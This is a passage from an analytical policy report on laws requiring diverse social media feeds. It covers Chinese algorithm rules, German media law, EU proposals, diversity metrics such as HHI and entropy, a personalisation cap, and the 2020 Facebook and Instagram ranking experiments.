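The Internet Society of China's *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), an industry standard for managing recommendation algorithms, took effect in December 2025. In July 2026 the regulator published a draft revision of China's general regulation on internet services. According to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), the draft would bar platforms from forcing people to use "intelligent" services, the category under which it also regulates recommendation. A draft on protecting minors online followed in September. Its 25 articles cover algorithm management, among other subjects, according to National Business Daily's *未成年人网络保护新规公开征求意见 25条细则织密制度之网*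 (2026).

### What the platforms say they changed

On 22 May 2025, the regulator reported the campaign's results. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had introduced a tool that shows users what they have recently watched and lets them adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social shopping platform, had added an "Explore More" button. Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*, adds that Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili had also altered their services. An official at the regulator conceded that some functions were ineffective, that much recommended content was low-quality and that feeds still fell short of public expectations.

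Douyin has explained its methods in the most detail. Its president, Han Shangyou, told an industry forum in March 2025 that users quickly tire of a single kind of content, so Douyin had given its ranking system more than 100 objectives and made it respond faster to what people search for (Li, Lei and Zhou, 2025, *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法*). Han has also said that Douyin groups similar videos, then scatters and recombines them before a user sees the feed (reproduced in ganhuoku.cn, 2025).

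The number of objectives is a poor guide to variety, because a model that predicted 100 different actions could still fill a feed with football. Scattering similar videos is more relevant, but Han did not say how far apart Douyin keeps them or how much the average feed changed.

Douyin also opened a website in March 2025 to explain its algorithm, as TechNode's *ByteDance’s Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) reported. It later added a slider that lets visitors add randomness to an imaginary user's recommendations, which makes the list more mixed. Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序 平台首次发布可交互的算法科普演示* reports more than 2 million visits to the site in under a year, but does not report how much randomness Douyin adds for real users. Xiaohongshu told the forum that it gives 50 percent of traffic "to users", which apparently means to posts by ordinary people,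 so the figure does not show how varied each person's feed is.

Independent researchers Shi and Li (2025) used test accounts to measure the variety of news on Douyin in *News Diversity Under Algorithms*. They found that the personalised news covered a wider mix of categories than chance would produce, and that the algorithm contributed more to this than users' own choices did. This fits Han's description but does not show that the campaign made a difference. Stories from many categories can also still share one point of view.

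Other Chinese research supports the regulator's concern. According to Tsinghua University, a 2023 paper by Piao and colleagues found that the more people interacted with a recommendation system, the more their access narrowed to a few topics. To escape, users had to reject things they would normally like and explore at random, and even that might not be enough. The two findings are compatible, because a feed can cover more categories than chance would produce and still be narrower than it was a month earlier.

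### Who uses the controls, and with what effect

Chinese platforms offer anti-cocoon tools with names such as "one-click cocoon-breaking". Wang and Zhang (2026), researchers at a national institute for popular science, find in *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”* that platforms generally put these tools deep in the settings menu and almost never advertise them. The researchers call usage "extremely low" but give no figure. They also noticed that the feed soon narrowed again unless the user responded positively to the new material.

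These observations are not a systematic test, and they concern the cocoon-breaking tools more than the off switch. As in Europe, it is unclear whether people can't find such controls or don't want them.

A trial on Douyin could help answer it. Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025), in *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, planned to divide 1,200 users into three equal groups. One would first read that switching personalisation off helps against overuse, and another that it broadens their sources of information. A week later these two groups would swap messages, while the third would read unrelated text both times. Participants would send screenshots of their settings, and a later survey would help show whether they had switched back. The trial can detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. If informed users mostly left personalisation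 on, making the switch easier to find would probably not raise its use much. The registry entry contains no results yet.

In an earlier experiment in 2022, researchers gave Douyin users incentives either to turn off personalisation or to stop using the app for four weeks. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports that those who turned off personalisation used Douyin less afterwards than the control group, said they worked or studied more efficiently, and viewed the app more negatively. Those who stopped using the app showed no significant change in use afterwards and reported worse mental health. Turning off personalisation seems to have been a better way to break the habit than giving up the app.

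The experiment was small, however. Its registration, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022), lists about 75 people per group and describes participants turning off personalisation by logging out of their accounts. Logging out probably also cut them off from the accounts they followed, so part of the effect may be unrelated to ranking.

Neither treatment changed the polarisation of opinions, but a study of this size would miss all but a large effect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups of n people, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the difference has to be at least about

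$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{75}} \approx 0.46 \text{ standard deviations}$$

The effect that Stray and colleagues found on affective polarisation, a related measure, was only about 0.03.

### Variety and "mainstream values"

A department of the regulator hosted the forum at which Han described Douyin's efforts against cocoons, and the forum's slogan was about upholding mainstream values. Other companies' figures that day concerned the prominence of media organisations instead. Weibo's chief executive reported that the number of top-ten trending topics hosted by media organisations had risen by 90 percent in the second half of 2024, and that 96 percent of trending current-affairs topics over the whole year came from the media. Weibo also gives extra weight to original posts that media organisations have labelled. Kuaishou, a short-video platform, had built what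 it called a "positive energy matrix" around mainstream media and government accounts.

News mostly comes from news organisations in any country, so the 96 percent may not be the result of the extra weight. But Article 13 of the 2022 rules allows platforms to carry news only from organisations within a scope that the state sets, so any re-ranking starts from a supply that the law has already narrowed.

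Article 14 forbids platforms to control trending lists to influence public opinion, while Article 11 requires them to promote approved values in the same lists. *Cyberspace body criticizes platforms for harming online environment* (Li, 2025) reports that the regulator took action against Weibo and Kuaishou in September 2025 for letting celebrity gossip and trivia dominate these lists. The regulator objected to the kind of content. Featuring fewer celebrities might well have made the lists more varied, but a list dominated by official announcements would have been just as repetitive.

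A discussion in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, shows how easily a call for diverse feeds can become a call to promote particular views. Chang and Fang (2026), in *别让算法“锁”住青年婚育观*, discuss a survey of 2,823 people aged 18 to 35, in which 76.6 percent said social media had influenced their views on marriage and having children. Fang, the party secretary of a university journalism school, argues that recommendation traps young people among like-minded posts, some of them full of extreme fear of marriage. He wants platforms to push less one-sided material, which is a diversity measure. He also wants them to give extra traffic to creators who promote equality, free choice and less materialism in relationships, and to remove posts that dwell on family conflict. These changes would show more encouraging posts to people anxious about marriage, but would not show more doubts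 to people who already approve of it.

Officials expect to regulate feeds further. Zhuang (2026), the head of the regulator, counts one-click cocoon-breaking among its achievements in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, but still lists cocoons as a problem. He promises stronger "value guidance" and further changes to how platforms distribute traffic. Qiushi's *健全网络生态治理长效机制* (2026), a commentary on the website of the party's theoretical journal, blames recommender systems for cocoons and calls for building mainstream values into them.

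The objection is therefore right about how Chinese officials use the argument for variety, but less convincing about where their power comes from. If China repealed Article 12, the state could still use Articles 6 and 11 to dictate what appears on front pages. If it instead repealed Articles 6, 11 and 13, Article 12 would only encourage platforms to space out similar posts.

The two powers also work differently inside a ranking formula. In the earlier example, a cap of two posts per topic filled the feed with two football posts and a news report that scored 0.60. Suppose an official news report scores 0.30. The cap alone leaves it out, but a bonus of 0.35 for approved sources raises its score to 0.65, so it replaces the other report. Both feeds contain two football posts and one news report, so a count of topics would rate them as equally varied, and only someone who can inspect the weights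 would see the bonus.

That makes a vague diversity duty risky even in a country with nothing like Article 11. If the law requires only "variety" and an official judges the result, a platform may learn which kinds of variety the official prefers.

### Which parts could work without that power

The off switch does not require anyone to judge content, and neither do the rules against impairing the service or pestering people to turn recommendations back on. Other countries could copy all three as they stand. The "not interested" rule is also neutral about content, and outsiders can test it by rejecting football on a set of test accounts and counting how much football appears over the following week.

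Other countries could also adopt the checklist's rules on trending lists. These require platforms to publish how they rank topics, with examples, and to keep logs of each topic's position and the data behind it. In China, platforms keep the logs for the authorities. Other countries could give independent researchers access to them, so that the researchers could look for bonuses like the one in the example, including any that a government had requested.

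Wang and Zhang suggest that research institutes, consumer associations or the media should regularly test how easy each platform's cocoon-breaking tools are to find and use, and publish a ranking. This would work in any country. They also recommend a whitelist that gives an initial boost to science content from leading institutions and well-known scholars. But somebody would have to draw up the list, and a government could later add other subjects to it.

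Scattering similar posts is harder to separate from judgements about content, because someone has to decide which posts are similar. A fixed limit, such as no more than two posts in a row on one topic, would leave an official little discretion, but a platform could get round it by treating each football club as a separate topic. A rule about variety of opinion would have to define which opinions count. German media law has tried to solve that problem by democratic means.

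Enforcement would be harder to copy. Six large Chinese platforms had changed their services within about six months of the campaign's start, whereas Meta gave Dutch users a lasting choice of feed only after losing in court. The maximum fine can hardly explain that speed. The authorities that enforce China's rules also issue news permits and decide whether platforms can keep publishing, so platforms have reason to cooperate even when a rule only encourages them to. A country that copied Article 17 without this leverage would need much larger fines.

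## German media law and the problem of defining a diverse feed

Germany's sixteen states, which are responsible for media law, have regulated ranking since 2020 through a joint agreement, the Interstate Media Treaty (Medienstaatsvertrag). Helberger, Leerssen and Van Drunen, researchers at the University of Amsterdam, described an early draft as probably the first proposal in Europe to impose binding diversity duties on social media algorithms. The treaty protects news providers' access to an audience, which is an older and narrower idea of diversity than giving each user a varied feed.

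### What the treaty asks of platforms

The treaty defines a "media intermediary" as a service that collects, selects and presents other people's journalism without combining it into an offering of its own. Search engines, social networks and video-sharing platforms qualify. The rules apply to those with more than a million monthly users in Germany.

Article 93 requires intermediaries to disclose how they select and rank content. A statute from the state media authorities, Germany's media regulators, has set out the details since 1 January 2025. *Statute on the regulation of media intermediaries comes into force* (Etteldorf, 2025) reports that the information must be in German and reachable within two clicks and without a log-in. It should cover what the ranking is meant to optimise, how far it is personalised and whether payment affects it.

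Article 94 forbids intermediaries from discriminating against journalistic content when they have a particularly strong influence on whether people see it. An intermediary discriminates if it departs from its usual ranking criteria for certain providers without an objective reason, such as a legal obligation or protecting the integrity of the service.

A platform can obey both articles and still show the football fan from the earlier example three football posts. If it ranks every publisher's posts by predicted engagement and discloses this, it treats the newspaper whose report scored 0.60 the same way as the sports sites whose posts scored higher. The newspaper would have a case if the platform had secretly halved its scores, but even then the user would have no claim to a news report.

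Separate rules cover the interfaces through which people reach television and streaming services, such as the start screen of a smart TV, where offerings of public value must be easy to find. The state media authorities have twice run procedures to decide which offerings qualify. The states want to encourage news, children's programmes and accessible formats, among other content. These rules determine which apps or channels are prominent on the screen, but viewers can still ignore them and watch only one genre.

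Helberger and her co-authors doubted that equal treatment would produce diversity and thought it might even reduce it. People have limited attention, so showing them a varied selection can mean favouring some material, which a strict ban on discrimination might prevent. The statute partly answers this objection, because a platform that applied a published quality criterion to every provider would not be departing from its usual criteria and so would probably be within the law.

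### The Spotify case and the reform

The transparency rule has led to a dispute over whether Germany can enforce it. The media authority for Berlin and Brandenburg told Spotify that the information it gave users was inadequate (heise online, *State Media Treaty before ECJ*), and Spotify went to court. The Berlin judges have asked the EU's highest court whether German law can require a service like Spotify to disclose its algorithms and selection criteria (MLex, *Questions on media intermediary services' transparency rules sent to ECJ*, 2025).

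EU law generally leaves the regulation of an online service to the country where it is based. Spotify is Swedish, and Meta, Google and TikTok run their European businesses from Ireland. If Germany loses, Article 93 may be hard to enforce against nearly all the platforms it was written for. Article 94 would also be harder to enforce, because regulators detect discrimination by comparing a platform's conduct with the criteria it has disclosed.

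Discrimination is hard to prove because a publisher can see its traffic fall but usually can't tell whether the platform changed the ranking for everyone. Helberger and colleagues criticised the draft treaty for letting only affected providers complain, which shut out researchers and civil society groups. In its *Forderungskatalog Medienintermediäre* (2024), the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia asked legislators to let it investigate on its own initiative and to require platforms to help establish the facts.

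The states are now reforming the treaty in two parts. The first mainly carries out EU law. It keeps the ban on discrimination and adds a reference to the special protection that the EU's Media Freedom Act gives media providers on very large platforms (Meese 2025, *Federal states propose new digital media treaty*). The heads of the state governments agreed on this part in June 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 August 2027 (DGKorff 2026, *Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrag*).

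The second part could change feeds themselves. On 16 September 2026 the states' broadcasting commission (Rundfunkkommission) decided to put a draft out for public consultation. Its *Vorschläge und Optionen für ein Maßnahmenpaket zur Sicherung der kommunikativen Grundlagen* (2025) sets out the options it has been considering. One is to extend findability to individual items in search results and feeds. Publishers of reliable content would label it by subject, and platforms' algorithms would give it preference in the ordinary feed, so users would not have to open a special news section.

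This preference would work in a ranking formula like the bonus for approved sources in the Chinese example. The safeguards therefore depend on who awards the label and whether a publisher can challenge a refusal in court.

The paper also considers fixing the ratio of organic to non-organic content and explaining to users how their feeds are put together. It calls "general diversity requirements" conceivable for services that lead people to journalism, but does not define them. In September, VAUNET, the association of private media companies, welcomed what it knew of the plans, which would make content from its members and other suppliers easier to find.

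### The proposal the EU did not adopt

While the European Parliament was considering the Digital Services Act, the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19 asked it to protect exposure diversity, meaning the diversity of what users see. ARTICLE 19's *Regulation of recommender systems in the EU's Digital Services Act* (2021) argued that platforms that earn money from engagement have no incentive to show people a wide range of content, and that smaller outlets and minority voices lose most.

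Despite its name, the proposal contained no quota for variety. Its main demand was "unbundling", which would require the largest platforms to let other companies rank the posts on their sites. A Facebook user could then choose a feed designed by a newspaper or a university. ARTICLE 19 also wanted feeds without profiling to be the default on all platforms. The Act as passed requires neither unbundling nor that default.

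The reasons for the omission are partly inferred. A direct duty to show varied content would have needed a definition of variety that worked in 27 countries with different parties, languages and minorities. It would also have invited the objection Helberger and colleagues raised in the German debate, that a regulator who prescribes ranking criteria can quickly end up with censorship or propaganda. Unbundling avoids both problems because it leaves the definition to competing companies. Legislators may have worried about its effect on privacy instead, since those companies would need data about users and their friends to personalise feeds.

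### Four democracies, four feeds

Any law that requires diverse feeds has to specify how they should be diverse. Natali Helberger argued in 2019 that this depends on what one thinks democracy needs from its citizens, and distinguished liberal, participatory, deliberative and critical views. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025), who study news recommenders, build on her account and conclude that there is arguably no single right approach.

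Suppose a city is about to vote on capping rents. Sixty percent of residents support the cap, 30 percent oppose it, and 10 percent, mostly people in temporary housing, want the city to build homes instead. A news app has room for ten articles.

On the liberal view, the app should help readers pursue their own interests and respect their privacy. Someone who cares only about football gets football, and variety matters because it gives people a real choice. On the participatory view, citizens should take part in public life, so even the football fan should see something about the vote. The articles should represent opinions roughly in proportion to their support, so ten articles on the vote would be split six, three and one. They could vary in tone and difficulty to reach different readers.

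A deliberative democrat wants people to weigh arguments on their merits, and so would give the three positions similar space, perhaps four, three and three articles, in a calm and factual style. Someone who takes the critical view suspects that mainstream coverage leaves some people out. They would give the residents in temporary housing much more than their one article in ten, and would not require them to write calmly.

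A feed can't satisfy all four versions of diversity at once, and the liberal version may require no political news. Some versions also depend on profiling because, as van Drunen and Vrijenhoek note, a system needs data on what a reader has already seen to offer them a new perspective. A strict rule against profiling could therefore rule out some of the more ambitious kinds of diversity.

### Turning a feed into numbers

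A regulator that had chosen one of these views would still need a way to measure compliance. Two common measures start from the share $p_x$ of the feed that each topic takes up. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squared shares, so a lower value means a more diverse feed. Entropy is higher when the feed is more diverse:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_x p_x^2 \qquad\qquad H = -\sum_x p_x \ln p_x$$

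Suppose the app can rank the day's news in two ways. The top ten in ranking A has five articles about the rent cap and one each about football, health, business, culture and the weather. The top ten in ranking B has three about the rent cap, three about football, two about health and two about culture.

| | Ranking A | Ranking B | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles per topic | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | |
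| HHI | 0.30 | 0.26 | B |
| Entropy | 1.50 | 1.37 | A |
| Entropy divided by its maximum for the topics present | 0.84 | 0.99 | B |

The HHI favours B because squaring gives the most weight to the largest topic, which fills half of A. Entropy favours A because it gives more weight to topics with a single article, and A has more of those. Dividing entropy by its maximum, a common adjustment, favours B again because it rewards an even spread over the topics present and ignores how many there are. A platform that could choose its own measure could call either ranking more diverse.

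None of these numbers measures viewpoints. If A's five articles on the rent cap cover all three positions and B's three all support it, A is better for a voter who wants to compare arguments, regardless of their HHI scores. To measure that, someone has to label each article's viewpoint. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek report that no off-the-shelf software does this, that labelling by hand is slow and costly, and that non-experts are likely to label articles inconsistently.

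Most technical research avoids the problem by measuring only how similar the items in a list are, partly because of the data available. Of 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender, 98 used the same dataset, from Microsoft's news site. The public datasets record what people clicked but lack much of the information needed to measure richer kinds of diversity. Labels made for one country's politics would also be of limited use in another.

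### A hard cap on personalisation

One proposal avoids deciding how much of each kind of content people should see. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, in *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, limit how far any user's feed can depart from what everyone else is shown. Maximal marginal relevance compares items within one list, whereas this rule compares users. For every user $i$ and every category of content $j$, it requires

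$$p_{ij} \geq \gamma \, \bar{p}_j$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the platform shows the user something from that category, and $\bar{p}_j$ is the average of that probability across all users. The cap parameter γ runs from 0, which allows full personalisation, to 1, which gives everyone the same mix. If football makes up 20 percent of what people see on average and γ is 0.5, football must make up at least 10 percent of every feed.

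The authors first tried a simpler rule that kept each feed within a fixed distance of the average, but they proved that it puts the whole burden on the minority. Suppose 70 percent of users want only left-leaning news and 30 percent want only right-leaning news. If every feed must stay within 35 percentage points of the average, the platform loses least by leaving the majority's feeds alone and changing the minority's.

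| Rule | Right-leaning share of the majority's feed | Left-leaning share of the minority's feed |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 0% |
| Within 35 points of the average | 0% | 50% |
| Cap with γ = 0.5 | 15% | 35% |

The cap makes each group see some of what the other reads. The minority still gets more unwanted content, as the authors acknowledge, but the split between the groups is much more even.

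The paper's main theorems concern a platform that doesn't know people's tastes in advance and has to learn them while obeying the cap. For $n$ users, $k$ categories and $T$ rounds of recommendations, the paper gives a method whose total shortfall, compared with the best feed that obeys the cap, grows no faster than about $n\sqrt{kT}$. The shortfall per recommendation is then at most about $\sqrt{k/T}$, a limit that halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The paper also proves that with two categories and γ of at most one half, no method can do substantially better. Because the comparison is with a feed that also obeys the cap, the theorems do not show how much users lose from the cap itself.

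The authors simulated this with film ratings, sorted into 18 genres, from 58 users of MovieLens, a recommendation website. They call the loss of benefit to users minor but give no percentage. The loss was larger when users were split between thrillers and romance than between thrillers and horror, and larger still with all 18 genres.

Film ratings probably understate how much benefit users would lose if the cap applied to news. Someone who gives thrillers an average of 4 stars and romances 3.5 would lose only 12.5 percent of the benefit if every thriller became a romance. People also rate films they have chosen to watch, so the romances they would have hated are mostly missing from the data. In the example with left- and right-leaning news, where readers get nothing from the other side's articles, a γ of 0.5 reduces the average user's benefit by 21 percent. The true loss for political news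 could lie anywhere between these cases. Experiments on Facebook have tested the separate question of whether exposure to the other side's articles changes attitudes.

The cap has practical advantages as a legal rule. A regulator would not have to decide how much fashion is equivalent to how much foreign news, and platforms would not have to show content that no user wants. In one version, an auditor calculates a penalty from what people were shown, which is easier to check than the probabilities inside a model. In the simulations, the platform preferred to pay a small penalty and keep personalising, so the penalty has to be large enough to prevent this.

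The cap's effect still depends on how the categories are chosen. If "politics" is one category, a feed of exclusively left-leaning articles can comply. To prevent this, a law would have to distinguish left from right, or supporters of the rent cap from opponents, which would require viewpoint labels that are hard to produce.

### Shown is not read

A varied feed also doesn't broaden what people read if they scroll past the variety. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared what a mobile news app recommended with what its users opened between January and June 2026, using logs of 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. The largest category made up 37 percent of the recommendations but 69 percent of the clicks.

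Part of that gap arises because people click on fewer articles than they are recommended. Someone who opens two articles can cover at most two topics, while a list of 60 recommendations can cover many. Park therefore compared each person's clicks with random samples of the same size from their recommendations. Before this correction, the average gap in entropy (divided by its maximum, as in the table above) was 0.288. After it, the gap was 0.032 among people with at least five clicks and close to zero among those with at least ten.

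Measured by the HHI, however, clicks remained more concentrated than the matched recommendations, by 0.082 in a group of 251 users with fuller records. Judged by entropy, people read almost as widely as the app recommended, but by the HHI they concentrated more on their favourite subjects. The two measures can therefore disagree in real audits as well as on invented feeds.

Headline sections accounted for 65 percent of clicks. When a recommendation list existed for the same day, only 11 percent of clicks were on an article in it, so a law that diversified the list would have left most of what these people opened unchanged. Recommended items would make up a larger share on TikTok, where the recommended feed is the main way to find videos. Park's logs don't record whether a recommended item appeared on the screen, or whether a person read an article after opening it.

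The audit also complicates the liberal view, because people's stated interests only partly predicted what they read. For 77 percent of users, the category they clicked most was among the interests they had listed, but shuffling the lists among users would still have produced a match for 62 percent.

### Who decides what counts

The hardest objection to a diversity duty is that somebody must assign viewpoints to articles or judge which sources deserve preference. Eskens (2022), in *Regulating News Recommender Systems in Light of the Rule of Law*, argues that the state must not decide which news media are less responsible than others and should leave that judgement to users and the news sector. She was writing about news organisations' own recommenders and does not think social networks enjoy media freedom. But a law that made Facebook favour responsible outlets would require the same judgement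 about the same newspapers.

The German states' options paper would judge media providers by how they work rather than by their political views. It would presume that a provider meets journalistic standards if it declares its independence from governments and parties, follows a recognised press code and has people check AI-generated content. A conservative weekly and a socialist daily could both qualify, and either could lose its privileges after serious or repeated breaches.

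This is a reasonable way to keep officials out of political arguments, but it rewards reliability without guaranteeing a range of opinion. If every outlet that qualified supported the rent cap, favouring them would make feeds less varied. ARTICLE 19 warned that promoting "authoritative" voices can drown out minority ones. The states want to explicitly open the findability privilege to local and regional services. That would help some small outlets, but not necessarily those with unpopular views.

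False balance is a problem for the deliberative model in particular. Giving three views of a rent cap equal space is defensible because residents disagree about what they want, but doing the same for the claim that vaccines cause autism would mislead readers about the evidence. Supporters of a diversity duty can reply that it should cover policy disputes but not settled questions of fact. That would remove the worst cases, but many disputes involve both policy and fact. In a dispute over a rent cap, for example, the two sides are likely to cite different studies on whether it reduces building.

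Proportional rules don't give fringe claims equal space, but they can still show them to more people. If videos from conspiracy channels make up 10 percent of what users see on average, a cap with γ = 0.5 requires them to fill at least 5 percent of every feed, including those of people who have never watched one. Borgs and colleagues concede that their model can't distinguish a protected minority's content from a hate group's. They suggest making the rule depend on a group's size in a more complicated way, but a persecuted minority and a hate group can be equally small. Platforms could first remove whatever breaks the law or their own rules, but lawful, worthless material would remain.

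Eskens would rather support good journalism with public money than regulate how news is ranked. Funding would not require anyone to label the viewpoint of each article, although someone would still have to choose the recipients. It would increase the supply of reliable reports and help news organisations build their own recommenders. But a platform that ranks by predicted engagement would still place a subsidised report that scores 0.60 below the third football post.

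## The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside researchers alter the feeds of consenting American users. Two of the experiments were the first large tests of ideas behind many feed laws. One replaced personalised ranking with a chronological feed, and the other reduced like-minded content, meaning posts from people, pages and groups that share the user's political leaning.

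The results describe the platforms as they were in 2020. The political scientist Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, points out that Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok. Researchers can no longer repeat the experiment on the earlier version of the app.

Seventeen academics worked with Meta's researchers. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes Michael Wagner, whose job was to evaluate the collaboration. He called the studies rigorous and transparent but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' overall independence.

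### How like-minded the feeds were

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) measured what adult Facebook users in the United States were seeing in the summer of 2020, before changing any feeds. They used a Meta classifier that scores each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). A page or group gets the average score of its audience. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, and sources at 0.6 or above as conservative. A gardening group with mostly conservative members would therefore be a like-minded source for a conservative, even if nobody in it mentioned politics.

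The median user got 50.4 percent of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from cross-cutting ones, which lean the other way. The rest came from sources in between. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, but slightly more users got less than a quarter. Political posts and news each made up only about 7 percent of what the median user saw. These figures fit the conclusion of *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommender systems and polarisation, that the evidence points more to people seeing a narrower range of content than to their being completely closed off from other views.

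Individual political news links had more divided audiences than the outlets that published them. Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues examined 640,000 such links and found that many reached mostly conservatives or mostly liberals. Far more had an almost exclusively conservative audience than an almost exclusively liberal one. Counting sources misses this division because a newspaper with a mixed readership can publish one article that circulates on the left and another that circulates on the right.

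Researchers dispute the cause of the division. González-Bailón and colleagues found that audiences were more separate for the links people saw than for the links they could have seen, and more separate still for those they clicked or shared. They concluded that ranking and users' behaviour both contributed. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, replied that ranking did not increase partisan segregation overall in the sample and period they studied.

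### Switching the ranking off

Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the effect of ranking directly. They recruited adult users through invitations at the top of Facebook and Instagram feeds and randomly assigned some of them to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The control group kept the ordinary ranked feed.

People used the chronological feed less. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that participants with the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time each day than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. The volunteers were unusually active users to begin with. The chronological group therefore spent about 21 percent less time than the ranked-feed group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). The drop of "as much as 50 percent" that Instagram's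 head quoted to Australian journalists was in engagement, which can fall further than time spent.

Some of that time went to other apps. Iyer reports that TikTok use rose by 2.19 hours over the whole period and YouTube use by 5.63 hours, together about five minutes a day. A law meant to reduce screen time would therefore reduce it by less than the drop in time spent on a single app.

The content of the feeds changed as well, and not all in the direction that critics of ranking would expect.

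| Type of content | Share of Facebook feeds | Change with chronological feed | Share of Instagram feeds | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The changes are relative to the starting shares. Users in the control group of the like-minded experiment saw an average of 267 posts a day on Facebook. For someone who sees that many, switching off Facebook's ranking would raise the number of posts from untrustworthy sources from about 7 a day to about 12, and cut the number of uncivil posts from between 8 and 9 to about 5. The ranking had apparently been showing people fewer posts from untrustworthy sources and more uncivil posts.

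The effect of ranking varies between networks. In William Brady's 2024 experiment on Bluesky, the feed ranked by engagement contained more political content than the chronological one, whereas in the 2020 experiment on Facebook the chronological feed contained more. Rules that require a chronological option could therefore increase political content on one network and reduce it on another.

On Facebook, the chronological feed also lowered the share of like-minded content by about a tenth, from 53.7 to 48.1 percent. The share of cross-cutting content fell too, from 20.7 to 18.7 percent, while the share from sources in between rose. Most of the like-minded content was there because of whom people followed and which groups they had joined, rather than how Facebook ranked posts. However, Facebook's past recommendations may have influenced those choices, and changing the ranking for three months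 could not undo them.

Three months of the chronological feed made no significant difference to people's political attitudes. The researchers measured polarisation over issues, affective polarisation (dislike of the other side's supporters), political knowledge and participation, including turnout.

A Tech Policy Press article on the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the election argues that a chronological feed is a poor alternative to test. Facebook's pool of posts had been shaped by ranking, so showing them all in chronological order gives hyperactive accounts an advantage that ranking would remove. Like the complaint from Instagram's head, this is an objection to strict chronological order, which laws such as the EU's Article 38 don't require.

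A related experiment kept the ranking but removed reshared posts from the feed. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 percent, while time spent fell by only about 5 percent. Participants also knew less about the news, because reshares had included both reliable and dubious reports. Polarisation again did not change significantly. Removing reshares did better than the chronological feed at reducing unreliable content, and the platform would lose less user time, but users would miss some useful news.

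### Cutting like-minded content by a third

Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter bubble theory's most obvious remedy, which is to show people fewer like-minded posts. Over the same three months, Facebook moved these posts down in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the participants. The researchers used the strongest demotion that would not leave some people with nearly empty feeds. The final sample was 23,377 people.

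Like-minded content fell from 53.7 percent of what people saw to 36.2 percent. On a typical day, the average participant saw 92 like-minded posts instead of 143. The share of content from cross-cutting sources rose by 7 percentage points, while the share from sources that were neither like-minded nor cross-cutting rose by about 10. People follow few accounts from the other side, so a platform that demotes like-minded posts has little opposing material to replace them with.

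Participants saw slightly less uncivil content and less from sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation. Their time on Facebook did not change significantly. They were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw and less likely to react to each cross-cutting post, so part of the preference for like-minded material evidently comes from users.

None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly, including affective polarisation, extremity of views, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, on voting and opinions of the candidates, was 0.056, with a range of 0.001 to 0.111, and pointed towards more partisan consistency. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on every measure. They also tested 272 effects in subgroups,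 such as people with more extreme views, and none was significant.

The sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of 0.019 standard deviations, smaller than the effect of about 0.03 that Stray and colleagues later measured for their alternative rankings. A lack of precision therefore probably doesn't explain the null result. A better explanation is that the treatment changed little of the material likely to affect political attitudes. Participants saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. If politics made up 13.5 percent of those posts, the same share as in Facebook feeds in the chronological experiment, only about seven of them were political. Participants could also still hear about politics from friends, television and the rest of the internet.

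Other experiments in the project suggest that no short change to Facebook could have achieved much during that election. One team paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Affective polarisation fell slightly among those who left, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout. If leaving the platform for six weeks barely changes attitudes, reordering posts for twelve weeks is unlikely to change them much.

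### Meta's emergency changes

The comparison feed changed during Guess's experiment. Meta feared unrest over false claims of voter fraud and made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, some of which made unreliable news less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Guess's paper had not reported these changes. Without that information, readers could conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation, although the experiment had partly measured an emergency version.

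Bagchi and colleagues used another dataset from Meta to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. The experiment had found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. (The table shows the same difference as a 68.8 percent increase from the ranked feed to the chronological one.) They argue that the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of this difference.

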